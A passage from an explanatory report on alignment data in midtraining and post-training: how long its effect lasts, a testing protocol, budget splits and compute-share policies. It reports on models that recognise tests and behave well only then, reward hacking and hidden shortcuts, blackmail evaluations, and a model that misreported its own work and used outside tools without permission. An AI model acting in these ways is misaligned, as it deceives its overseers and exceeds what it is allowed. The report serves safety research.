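The documents had taught the missing rules fairly well, since controls almost never used them. Fine-tuning on the other rules then made the models use the missing rules less, even though no example marked them as wrong, possibly because the models learned to write the version of the language they saw in the examples. If alignment training works in a similar way, demonstrating only part of a constitution could weaken the parts left out. Larger models lost less, but they had also trained on more documents.

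Most of these results come from one training run per condition. Baines and colleagues also note that their main task is simple, and that frontier laboratories may have better methods than the published ones used in the study. Assigning crews by an arbitrary list of rules is also quite different from being honest, which a base model has already learned a great deal about.

### Reinforcement learning and weight transfer

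To test reinforcement learning, Baines and colleagues needed a model that could already reason. Building one from a midtrained base would have required a full post-training run, so they used weight transfer, or grafting, which adds the parameter changes from midtraining to the finished model:

new model = finished model + (midtrained base − original base)

In the earlier example of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with post-training as large as pretraining, grafting would cut the compute for a revised continuation from about 18,200 H100-hours to 36.

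Researchers grafted charter documents onto Gemma 4 26B, then trained it on cases where the crew the charter favored was also the cheapest. After supervised fine-tuning, it followed the charter more often than a control when the charter and price conflicted. The paper's main text puts the difference at 34 percentage points, but its full results give rates of 40% and 20%, a difference of 20 points. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. Following the charter and choosing the lowest price earn the same reward in the training cases, so a model may learn whichever is easier, and adding up prices may be easier than applying seven rules in order.

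When the model could reason in writing, the documents gave a moderate advantage that shrank only slightly during reinforcement learning. The model often discussed the charter, sometimes in phrases it had read only in the documents, and then still chose the cheapest crew. The comparison is not exact because the control graft had trained on 50 million tokens and the charter graft on 190 million.

Grafting also cannot show whether the documents' effect survives post-training, because the effect is added after post-training. A developer has to train the grafted model further to learn anything about persistence. Grafting can fail outright too. A Gemma 4 31B model with grafted Python 4 documents solved none of the test problems in the language until it had trained on some examples. Grafting is useful for screening documents, but a developer should repeat the final test with ordinary midtraining.

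### Whether models revert to their pretraining

An older theory seems to suggest that early alignment training should last. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that later fine-tuning tends to push a model back towards what it learned in pretraining, a property the paper calls elasticity. It compares the model to two connected springs. A larger dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring, which stretches less under the same force.

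Their theorem treats the model as a program that compresses data, since predicting text well makes it possible to store it in less space. If a small amount of new data disturbs the model, then, up to a constant factor,

loss of fit to alignment data ≈ (pretraining size ÷ alignment data size) × loss of fit to pretraining data

With 15 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 150 million tokens of alignment data, the model would lose its fit to the alignment data about 100,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

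In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster before the decline slowed. Larger models and models with more pretraining also deteriorated faster at first. In another experiment, they saved a model at three points during fine-tuning and found that training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave a lower error than the reverse. This held in all 27 comparisons, though in one the errors were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721).

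If models do return to their early training, putting alignment data there seems sensible. Tice and colleagues report a similar return in the post announcing their study. Harmless fine-tuning weakened the effect of post-training, and the models moved back towards their misalignment rates from midtraining.

The dispatch results are hard to reconcile with this theory. By the theory's measure, 190 million tokens is tiny compared with pretraining, so the charter documents' loss of influence is unsurprising. But the 164 examples that replaced that influence were far fewer still. The models also did not simply return to their pretraining. The charter is fictional, so no base model could have learned it there, yet 164 examples were enough to make the control follow it in most cases.

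The theorem does not account for the order of training. It describes a model trained on all the datasets together, so it gives no extra influence to recent data or to examples that closely match the test. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment, and their theorem assumes a particular distribution of the data. A reasonable reading of both results is that a model tends to fall back on early training when later data barely covers a situation, and to follow the later data when it is specific. Early alignment data would then be most useful in situations that post-training never covers, but the weak results on undemonstrated rules suggest its effect is limited even there.

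### Why the findings differ

The main experiments differ in what came after the documents and in how the researchers tested the models.

| Study | Later training | Test | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Chat and preference training, including some safety data | Multiple-choice questions | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Demonstrations of the same specification | Agent with company email | Yes |
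| Kutasov and colleagues | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Honeypots and an automated audit | Yes |
| OpenAI | Reasoning training without safety data | Multiple-choice questions | Yes, but less |
| OpenAI | Same | Agent tasks | Not on average |
| Baines and colleagues | Examples consistent with both policies | New dispatch cases | Yes |
| Baines and colleagues | Same, with 2% conflicting examples | New dispatch cases | Barely |

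**Conflict between stages** has the clearest support, because Baines and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning examples. It could also explain why the effect lasted in Claude, where the reinforcement learning rewarded the same kind of behaviour as the documents. In an ordinary training run, the conflict could be accidental, as when a coding task rewards a model for cheating. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* gives another example, in which 6.6% to 7.3% of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning that induced misbehaviour, whether or not the base model had alignment pretraining. When the fine-tuning included a prompt that strongly called for the bad behaviour, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%.

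How similar the test is to the training documents also matters. OpenAI tested the same three models throughout, and the differences between them faded as the tests became less similar to the documents. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment rather than a measurement of midtraining, but Anthropic has more experience than most with this kind of training. Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because documents about Claude's constitution reduced blackmail without describing the blackmail test.

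The lack of safety training could plausibly explain OpenAI's result, but nobody has tested this. OpenAI never trained its models on demonstrations that connected the documents to the models' own role as an assistant. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the benefit of early data on the dilemmas mostly disappeared when the fine-tuning answers did not match it. Repeating OpenAI's experiment with the same safety data added to the training of all three models would show whether the documents make that data more effective.

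The content of the documents may also matter. OpenAI used stories about AIs in general, while Li and colleagues explained the rules that their model would later see in demonstrations. But Baines and colleagues used thousands of varied documents to explain their rules, and this did not protect the rules from conflicting examples. Some of the disagreement may also come from the choice of model or from chance. O'Brien and colleagues found that their midtraining effect lasted through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it was reliable at only one of their three model sizes.

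### A test protocol

A developer can test its own documents by training several versions of one base model, then giving them all the same later training. Each step below could show that the documents are not worth using, or that they work for a different reason than the developer thinks.

A fair test compares three versions of the model trained on the same number of tokens. The first trains on alignment documents and replay data. The second replaces the documents with ordinary text. The third replaces them with text about AI that does not describe good behaviour, to check whether the subject alone has an effect. If the first version behaves no better than the second, the documents have failed. If the third does as well as the first, the documents' careful explanations of good behaviour made no difference.

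**A fourth version gets the alignment content in fine-tuning, as conversations, after midtraining on ordinary text.** Tice and colleagues were keen to try a related comparison, suggested by a commenter, that uses the same documents after ordinary pretraining. The developer should match the number of tokens the model learns to predict in each method and tune the learning rate separately for each. If the fourth version does as well as the first, midtraining has no advantage for this content, and the developer can use fine-tuning, which is easier to revise.

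**Post-training should be realistic.** All four versions should go through the developer's normal safety training and its reinforcement learning on coding and tool use. Testing them at several points during this training shows whether the advantage is stable. An advantage that keeps shrinking is a failure even if some of it remains at the end of a shortened run, because the full run may remove the rest.

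The later training takes most of the compute. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of documents, plus an equal amount of replay data, takes about 34 H100-hours. Training four versions with three seeds each would take roughly 400 H100-hours and cost $1,100. But reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took 95,900 GPU-hours, so repeating it for all twelve models would take more GPU-hours than pretraining did. A developer could give all twelve a shortened reinforcement learning run, then do the full run on the best document-trained version and its control.

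The developer can search for training examples that conflict with the specification by asking a model to compare each fine-tuning answer with it and to check high-scoring attempts from reinforcement learning for broken rules. Suppose 0.1% of 2 million conversations conflict with the specification. A model that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 22,000 conversations, only 2,000 of them real conflicts. Someone would then have to review the flagged conversations or run a more careful second check.

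The developer should also deliberately add known conflicts at rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%, and measure how quickly behaviour gets worse. The test has failed if behaviour collapses at a conflict rate close to the one the search found in the real data, or at a rate too low for the search to detect reliably. The developer should vary the absolute number of conflicts separately from the percentage, because nobody knows whether 164 bad examples would matter among 2 million good ones.

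**The tests should cover actions as well as answers.** The models should work as agents in situations the documents and demonstrations do not cover, including cases where following the rules has a downside. The clearest failure is a model that describes the rules correctly in chat and then acts like the control. The models should also face prompts that resemble the post-training data. According to Qureshi's summary of a podcast with the researcher Owain Evans, several common fixes made models look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the original misalignment often returned under certain prompts.

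A better score can also mislead if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. The developer can compare how often each version mentions being tested, and whether its behaviour changes when the scenario looks more realistic. Written reasoning may not reveal whether a model recognises a test. Lindsey reports that recent Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and recommends inspecting models' internal activations. If the version with documents loses its advantage whenever nothing suggests a test, the documents have probably taught it to recognise tests.

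## Working out a split across the stages

A developer that can measure how alignment data at each stage changes the finished model can, in principle, calculate how to divide its budget. The standard method from economics is to compare what the next dollar would achieve at each stage.

### Equal returns from the next dollar

Let xᵢ be the amount of alignment data at stage i and pᵢ its price per unit, including the generation, training and replay terms of the earlier cost formula. B is the total budget. M is the expected misalignment of the finished model: its misalignment rate averaged over the situations it will meet, with more weight on situations that are common or where a bad action would do more harm. The developer's problem is to

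minimise M(x₁, …, xₙ) subject to p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ ≤ B

The return on the next dollar at stage i is

rᵢ = −(∂M/∂xᵢ) ÷ pᵢ

where ∂M/∂xᵢ is the change in M from one more unit of data at that stage, with the other stages held fixed. The minus sign makes a reduction in misalignment count as a positive return.

If r₁ is larger than r₂, moving a dollar from stage 2 to stage 1 lowers misalignment by r₁ − r₂. Returns usually diminish, so r₁ falls and r₂ rises as the money moves, and the developer should stop moving it when the two returns are equal. At the best split, every stage that gets any money has the same return, λ, which is also how much one more dollar of total budget would lower misalignment. A stage gets nothing if its first dollar would lower misalignment by less than λ.

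In an invented example, a developer has $100,000 to divide between alignment documents in midtraining and demonstrations in fine-tuning. If it spends d thousand dollars on documents and s thousand on demonstrations, the misalignment rate in percent is

M = 60 − 4√d − 3√s

Spending the next $1,000 on documents lowers the misalignment rate by about 2/√d percentage points, while spending it on demonstrations lowers the rate by about 1.5/√s. The two reductions are equal, at 0.25 points, when the developer spends $64,000 on documents and $36,000 on demonstrations, which gives a misalignment rate of 10%. An even split gives 10.5%, so a developer with returns like these would gain little from finding the exact optimum.

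### When one stage depends on another

The example assumes that documents have the same effect whether or not demonstrations follow them. But Li and colleagues found that the two together worked far better than either alone on one of their models. To see how much this matters, suppose that demonstrations work as before, but documents help only by making demonstrations more effective:

M = 60 − 3√s − 0.5√(d × s)

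| Documents | Demonstrations | Rate if the stages are independent | Rate if documents need demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | 30% | 30% |
| $33,000 | $67,000 | 12.5% | 11.9% |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| $64,000 | $36,000 | 10% | 18% |
| $100,000 | $0 | 20% | 60% |

The best split is now about $33,000 for documents and $67,000 for demonstrations, roughly the reverse of the original answer. A developer that tested each stage separately would make a worse mistake. It would find that documents alone do nothing, spend the whole budget on demonstrations and end up with a rate of 30%. Moving $1,000 to documents would lower the rate to about 25%. The developer therefore has to measure the return at each stage with the other stages in place.

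Two stages can also complement each other at one budget and substitute for each other at another. For example, the documents added little for Qwen3-32B once it had been trained on enough demonstrations with reasoning. The published data aren't enough to find the best split, because Li and colleagues tried only two amounts of documents when they varied the number of demonstrations. We can therefore plot a curve for the return on demonstrations but not for the return on documents.

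### Fixed costs, order and other complications

Equalizing returns across stages is a useful guide only if the developer can move money in small amounts. Once pretraining has finished, changing its data means repeating the run. If the rerun cost $60,000 in the first example, the developer would have $40,000 left for documents and demonstrations, and the best split of that would give a rate of 28.4%. To be worth the rerun, the new pretraining data would have to lower the rate by more than 18 percentage points on its own. When fixed costs are large, a developer should compare the results of complete plans instead of the return on the next dollar at each stage.

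The order of training matters too, because later data can undo the effect of earlier data, as a few contradictory examples did in the dispatch experiment. In that situation, the best use of the next dollar might be to remove bad examples from the ordinary fine-tuning data, which the formula leaves out.

When a model almost never misbehaves on a test, the measured return is close to zero at every stage, even if the stages would differ on a harder test. Small differences also take many test cases to detect. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 20% misbehavior rate from a 10% rate takes about 200 cases per version of the model, but distinguishing 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,700.

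Returns can also be negative. Too many documents about conditional misbehaviour made O'Brien and colleagues' models worse, and Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning hid shortcuts without stopping them. If no remaining option has a positive return, the developer should leave the rest of the budget unspent.

Some alignment data also makes a model more capable. If a preference pair costs $1 and the developer would have paid 60 cents for its effect on capability, only 40 cents should count against the alignment budget. If the data makes the model less capable, which is called an alignment tax, the value of the lost capability should be added to the cost.

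### A worked case for one large model

The next example is also invented, but its prices come from the runs described earlier. The model has 100 billion active parameters and is pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. At the hardware efficiency and October rental price used before, pretraining takes about 10.5 million H100-hours. Post-training adds another 10%, so the final run costs about $32 million.

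The developer adds 300 million tokens of alignment documents after midtraining, along with an equal amount of replay data, and 10 million tokens of demonstrations in fine-tuning. It includes 20,000 alignment tasks in reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per task and 10,000 tokens per attempt. Before doing this, it tries ten versions of the data, each with a tenth of the normal post-training. It also trains a control without alignment data through the full post-training to check whether the benefit lasts.

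| Item | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on documents and replay data | 320 | $900 |
| Training on demonstrations | 5 | $14 |
| Alignment tasks in reinforcement learning | 51,000 | $140,000 |
| Writing documents and demonstrations | bought from another developer | $12,000 |
| Trial versions and control | 2.1 million | $5.8 million |
| Evaluation | 800 | $62,000 |

The reinforcement learning figure assumes the same low hardware efficiency as Olmo 3's reasoning run. Writing costs $10 per million tokens, and the pipeline writes four tokens for each one it keeps. Evaluation covers 5,000 cases for each of 12 models, and people check 3,000 of the transcripts at $20 each. These figures exclude salaries.

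More FLOP for the final run would not improve the result here. Alignment training uses about 0.03% as many FLOP as pretraining and 0.4% of the final run's GPU-hours. The trial versions and control use 18% as many GPU-hours as the whole final run and account for about 96% of the alignment budget. The developer could instead use the compute for the ten trial versions to train the model on about 2 trillion more tokens of documents, hundreds of times more than any experiment described here has used.

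Running the ten trials on a model with a tenth of the active parameters would save about $2.6 million, but experiments would still cost more than alignment training. Reinforcement learning would need about 40 times as many alignment tasks to cost as much as the experiments in the table. The conclusion would change if the developer revised data in pretraining, because even one revision would require repeating the whole run.

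Even the experiments may not strain a large company's budget. According to Gan, Anthropic reported in its stock-market registration statement that it spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. The whole $6 million programme would be about 0.1% of that. A company of this size is more likely to be limited by researchers' time and a shortage of reliable tests.

The table also shows that spending at a stage does not measure its importance. Reinforcement learning takes 99% of the alignment training compute because each attempt uses so much, and no one has shown that it removes the most misalignment. To find that out, the developer could use four of its trial versions to test documents and demonstrations separately, together and not at all. Two more versions could each double the amount of one of them. If either doubling lowered the misalignment rate by 2 points,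 demonstrations would be the better purchase, because doubling them would cost about $400, compared with about $13,000 for documents. The last four trials could test better-written data of the same size. With one training run per version, only large differences would be reliable.

### Improving data before adding more

Some developers may do better with the simpler rule of improving their data until further rewriting stops helping, and only then adding more. The strongest evidence for this is Anthropic's advice data, where rewriting the answers produced most of the improvement.

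Suppose that, in the first invented example, better writing raised the effect of documents from 4√d to 5√d. The developer could then reach the same 10% rate with about $73,500 instead of $100,000, so the improvement would be worth up to $26,500 to it. It would be worth more if the developer could reuse the method for its next model.

Nobody knows in advance which change will improve the data, so a developer has to try several and measure the results. This rule therefore also leads it to spend most of its budget on experiments.

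### Spending until a model meets a release standard

A developer can also fix the highest acceptable misalignment, m, rather than the budget, and minimise spending subject to M ≤ m. The best split still has equal returns at each stage. In the first example, reaching 10% misalignment costs $100,000 and reaching 5% costs $121,000, with 64% of the money going to documents in both cases.

This rule is appealing because it gives more alignment training to models that are harder to align, which a fixed percentage would not do. It also gives a company a reason to stop when its methods are not good enough.

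OpenAI faced that decision with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Astra was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and worse about pushing ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

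Zeff reports that OpenAI chose to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable, rather than keep spending on GPT-6.1 Astra until it passed. That can be the better choice if fixing the current model would cost almost as much as building a safer successor. The case is good evidence that a release standard can stop a launch, but OpenAI's public statements do not show how much it would have cost to get the model to pass or whether more alignment training would have worked.

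A company also has to decide what counts as passing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to "sufficiently" minimise the risks of a model with highly dangerous capabilities before deploying it. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Jackson supports the decision to hold back the model but objects to a private company making it.

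Any standard becomes weaker when a developer tests many versions of a model against it. If a version that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer that tries ten such versions has a 40% chance of seeing at least one pass. The developer would need a separate test that it had not used to choose among versions.

A release standard may also apply too late. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a stricter form of this rule, in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety argument unconvincing. Westover argues that blocking dangerous deployments does not prevent other harms, such as theft of the company's research, and compares the policy to braking only when a car is close to a cliff. He also expects auditors to rely on unprincipled judgments under strong pressure to let development continue,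 because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe.

Standards can apply before release, which would answer part of this objection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxing models during research and testing their alignment for internal use. But even with earlier tests, someone must still judge how much evidence is enough.

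### Minimum shares of compute

A minimum share commits a company to safety spending before it knows what its tests will show. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and suggests policies for it. According to Gan's summary, the proposals include minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research, limits on the model that a company uses for research, and a monthly ceiling on risk.

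The best argument for a minimum share is that companies have reason to spend too little, because each pays the full cost of its safety research while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. Outsiders can also audit compute more easily than they can judge the quality of alignment data. Lifland argues that enforcing almost any restriction on the inputs to AI research would require audited disclosures of compute use, even if the restriction does not mention compute.

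Choosing the percentage is harder. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, by the LessWrong user ptd (2026), suggests spending 25% of compute on safety once models reach 205 on an index of general capability. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% is based on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs. That is a weak basis, because AI developers are still looking for methods that work, unlike builders of nuclear plants, who know which safeguards they are paying for.

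Dean and Larsen instead consider a 15% cap on the compute that goes to capabilities. They estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid progress expected from automated AI research by about a year. In an illustration of a somewhat looser limit, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of a company's compute and other research rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so even a severe limit on capabilities research might not increase safety research by the same amount.

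None of these percentages makes sense for a training run. In the worked case, 25% of the final run would be enough to train on about 5.5 trillion tokens of alignment documents, 1,000 times the largest amount Tice and colleagues used. The same percentage of research compute could support many experiments, and it would be about four times the 6% Anthropic reported. A company could still meet the minimum by running large but uninformative experiments, so the rule works best where a lack of compute is holding safety research back.

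### Gan's model of a whole laboratory

Gan's model shows how spending a larger share of compute on safety might lower risk, and which other use that compute should come from. In the model, a laboratory divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The shares start at 50%, 5% and 45%, and total compute doubles every six months. With these shares, the laboratory takes 18 months to go from an AI that can automate coding to one that surpasses human experts in every field.

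Capability research has diminishing returns. Halving its share slows progress by about 30% at a given level of capability and total compute, and it delays the endpoint by 4.1 months. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, that reduces the danger from every later model:

danger per month = (risk from operating models + risk from advancing them × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control over AI. If H is the total danger over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In an example from Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a danger of 1% a month for a year adds up to H = 0.12, or a probability of about 11%.

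In the model, half of safety learning happens without dedicated compute, for instance from studying AI systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning overall by only about a fifth.

Under the baseline, customers lose at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months. The table shows what happens when all the additional safety compute comes from customers.

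| Policy | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 5% | 75% |
| Constant higher share | 14.8% | 58% |
| More safety research early | over a third at first, 5% from the halfway point | 51% |

Early safety research does more good because its results protect against all the danger that follows. Customers also give up less, since the laboratory's models and total compute are still relatively small. If the original probability is 25%, the early policy lowers it to 14%.

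The best policy again equalises returns, now across safety research, capability research and serving customers. Taking compute from customers costs them services immediately, while taking it from capability research delays better models but gives safety research more time. In the baseline, it is better to take compute from customers if they can use more than 63.5% of the laboratory's compute once capability research is finished. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, it becomes the better source, because taking compute from it then causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On that basis, Gan concludes that additional safety compute should come from capability research, though the 73% also includes free users and the company's own use of its models.

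These probabilities follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower that probability to 40%. In a pessimistic variant, safety research is less productive, its results carry over poorly to stronger models, and some of it advances capability. Raising the safety share to 14.5% in this variant lowers the probability only from 98.6% to 98.1%. The model covers a single laboratory and represents its rivals only by a limit on delay.

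The safety share in Gan's model goes toward knowledge that makes all later models less dangerous, while alignment data in a training run changes only the model being trained. In the worked case, the trial versions would count as safety research if their purpose was to learn how to align models, but the final run would count as capability research. A safety share of 14.8% is therefore compatible with a training run that spends far less than 1% of its compute on alignment data.
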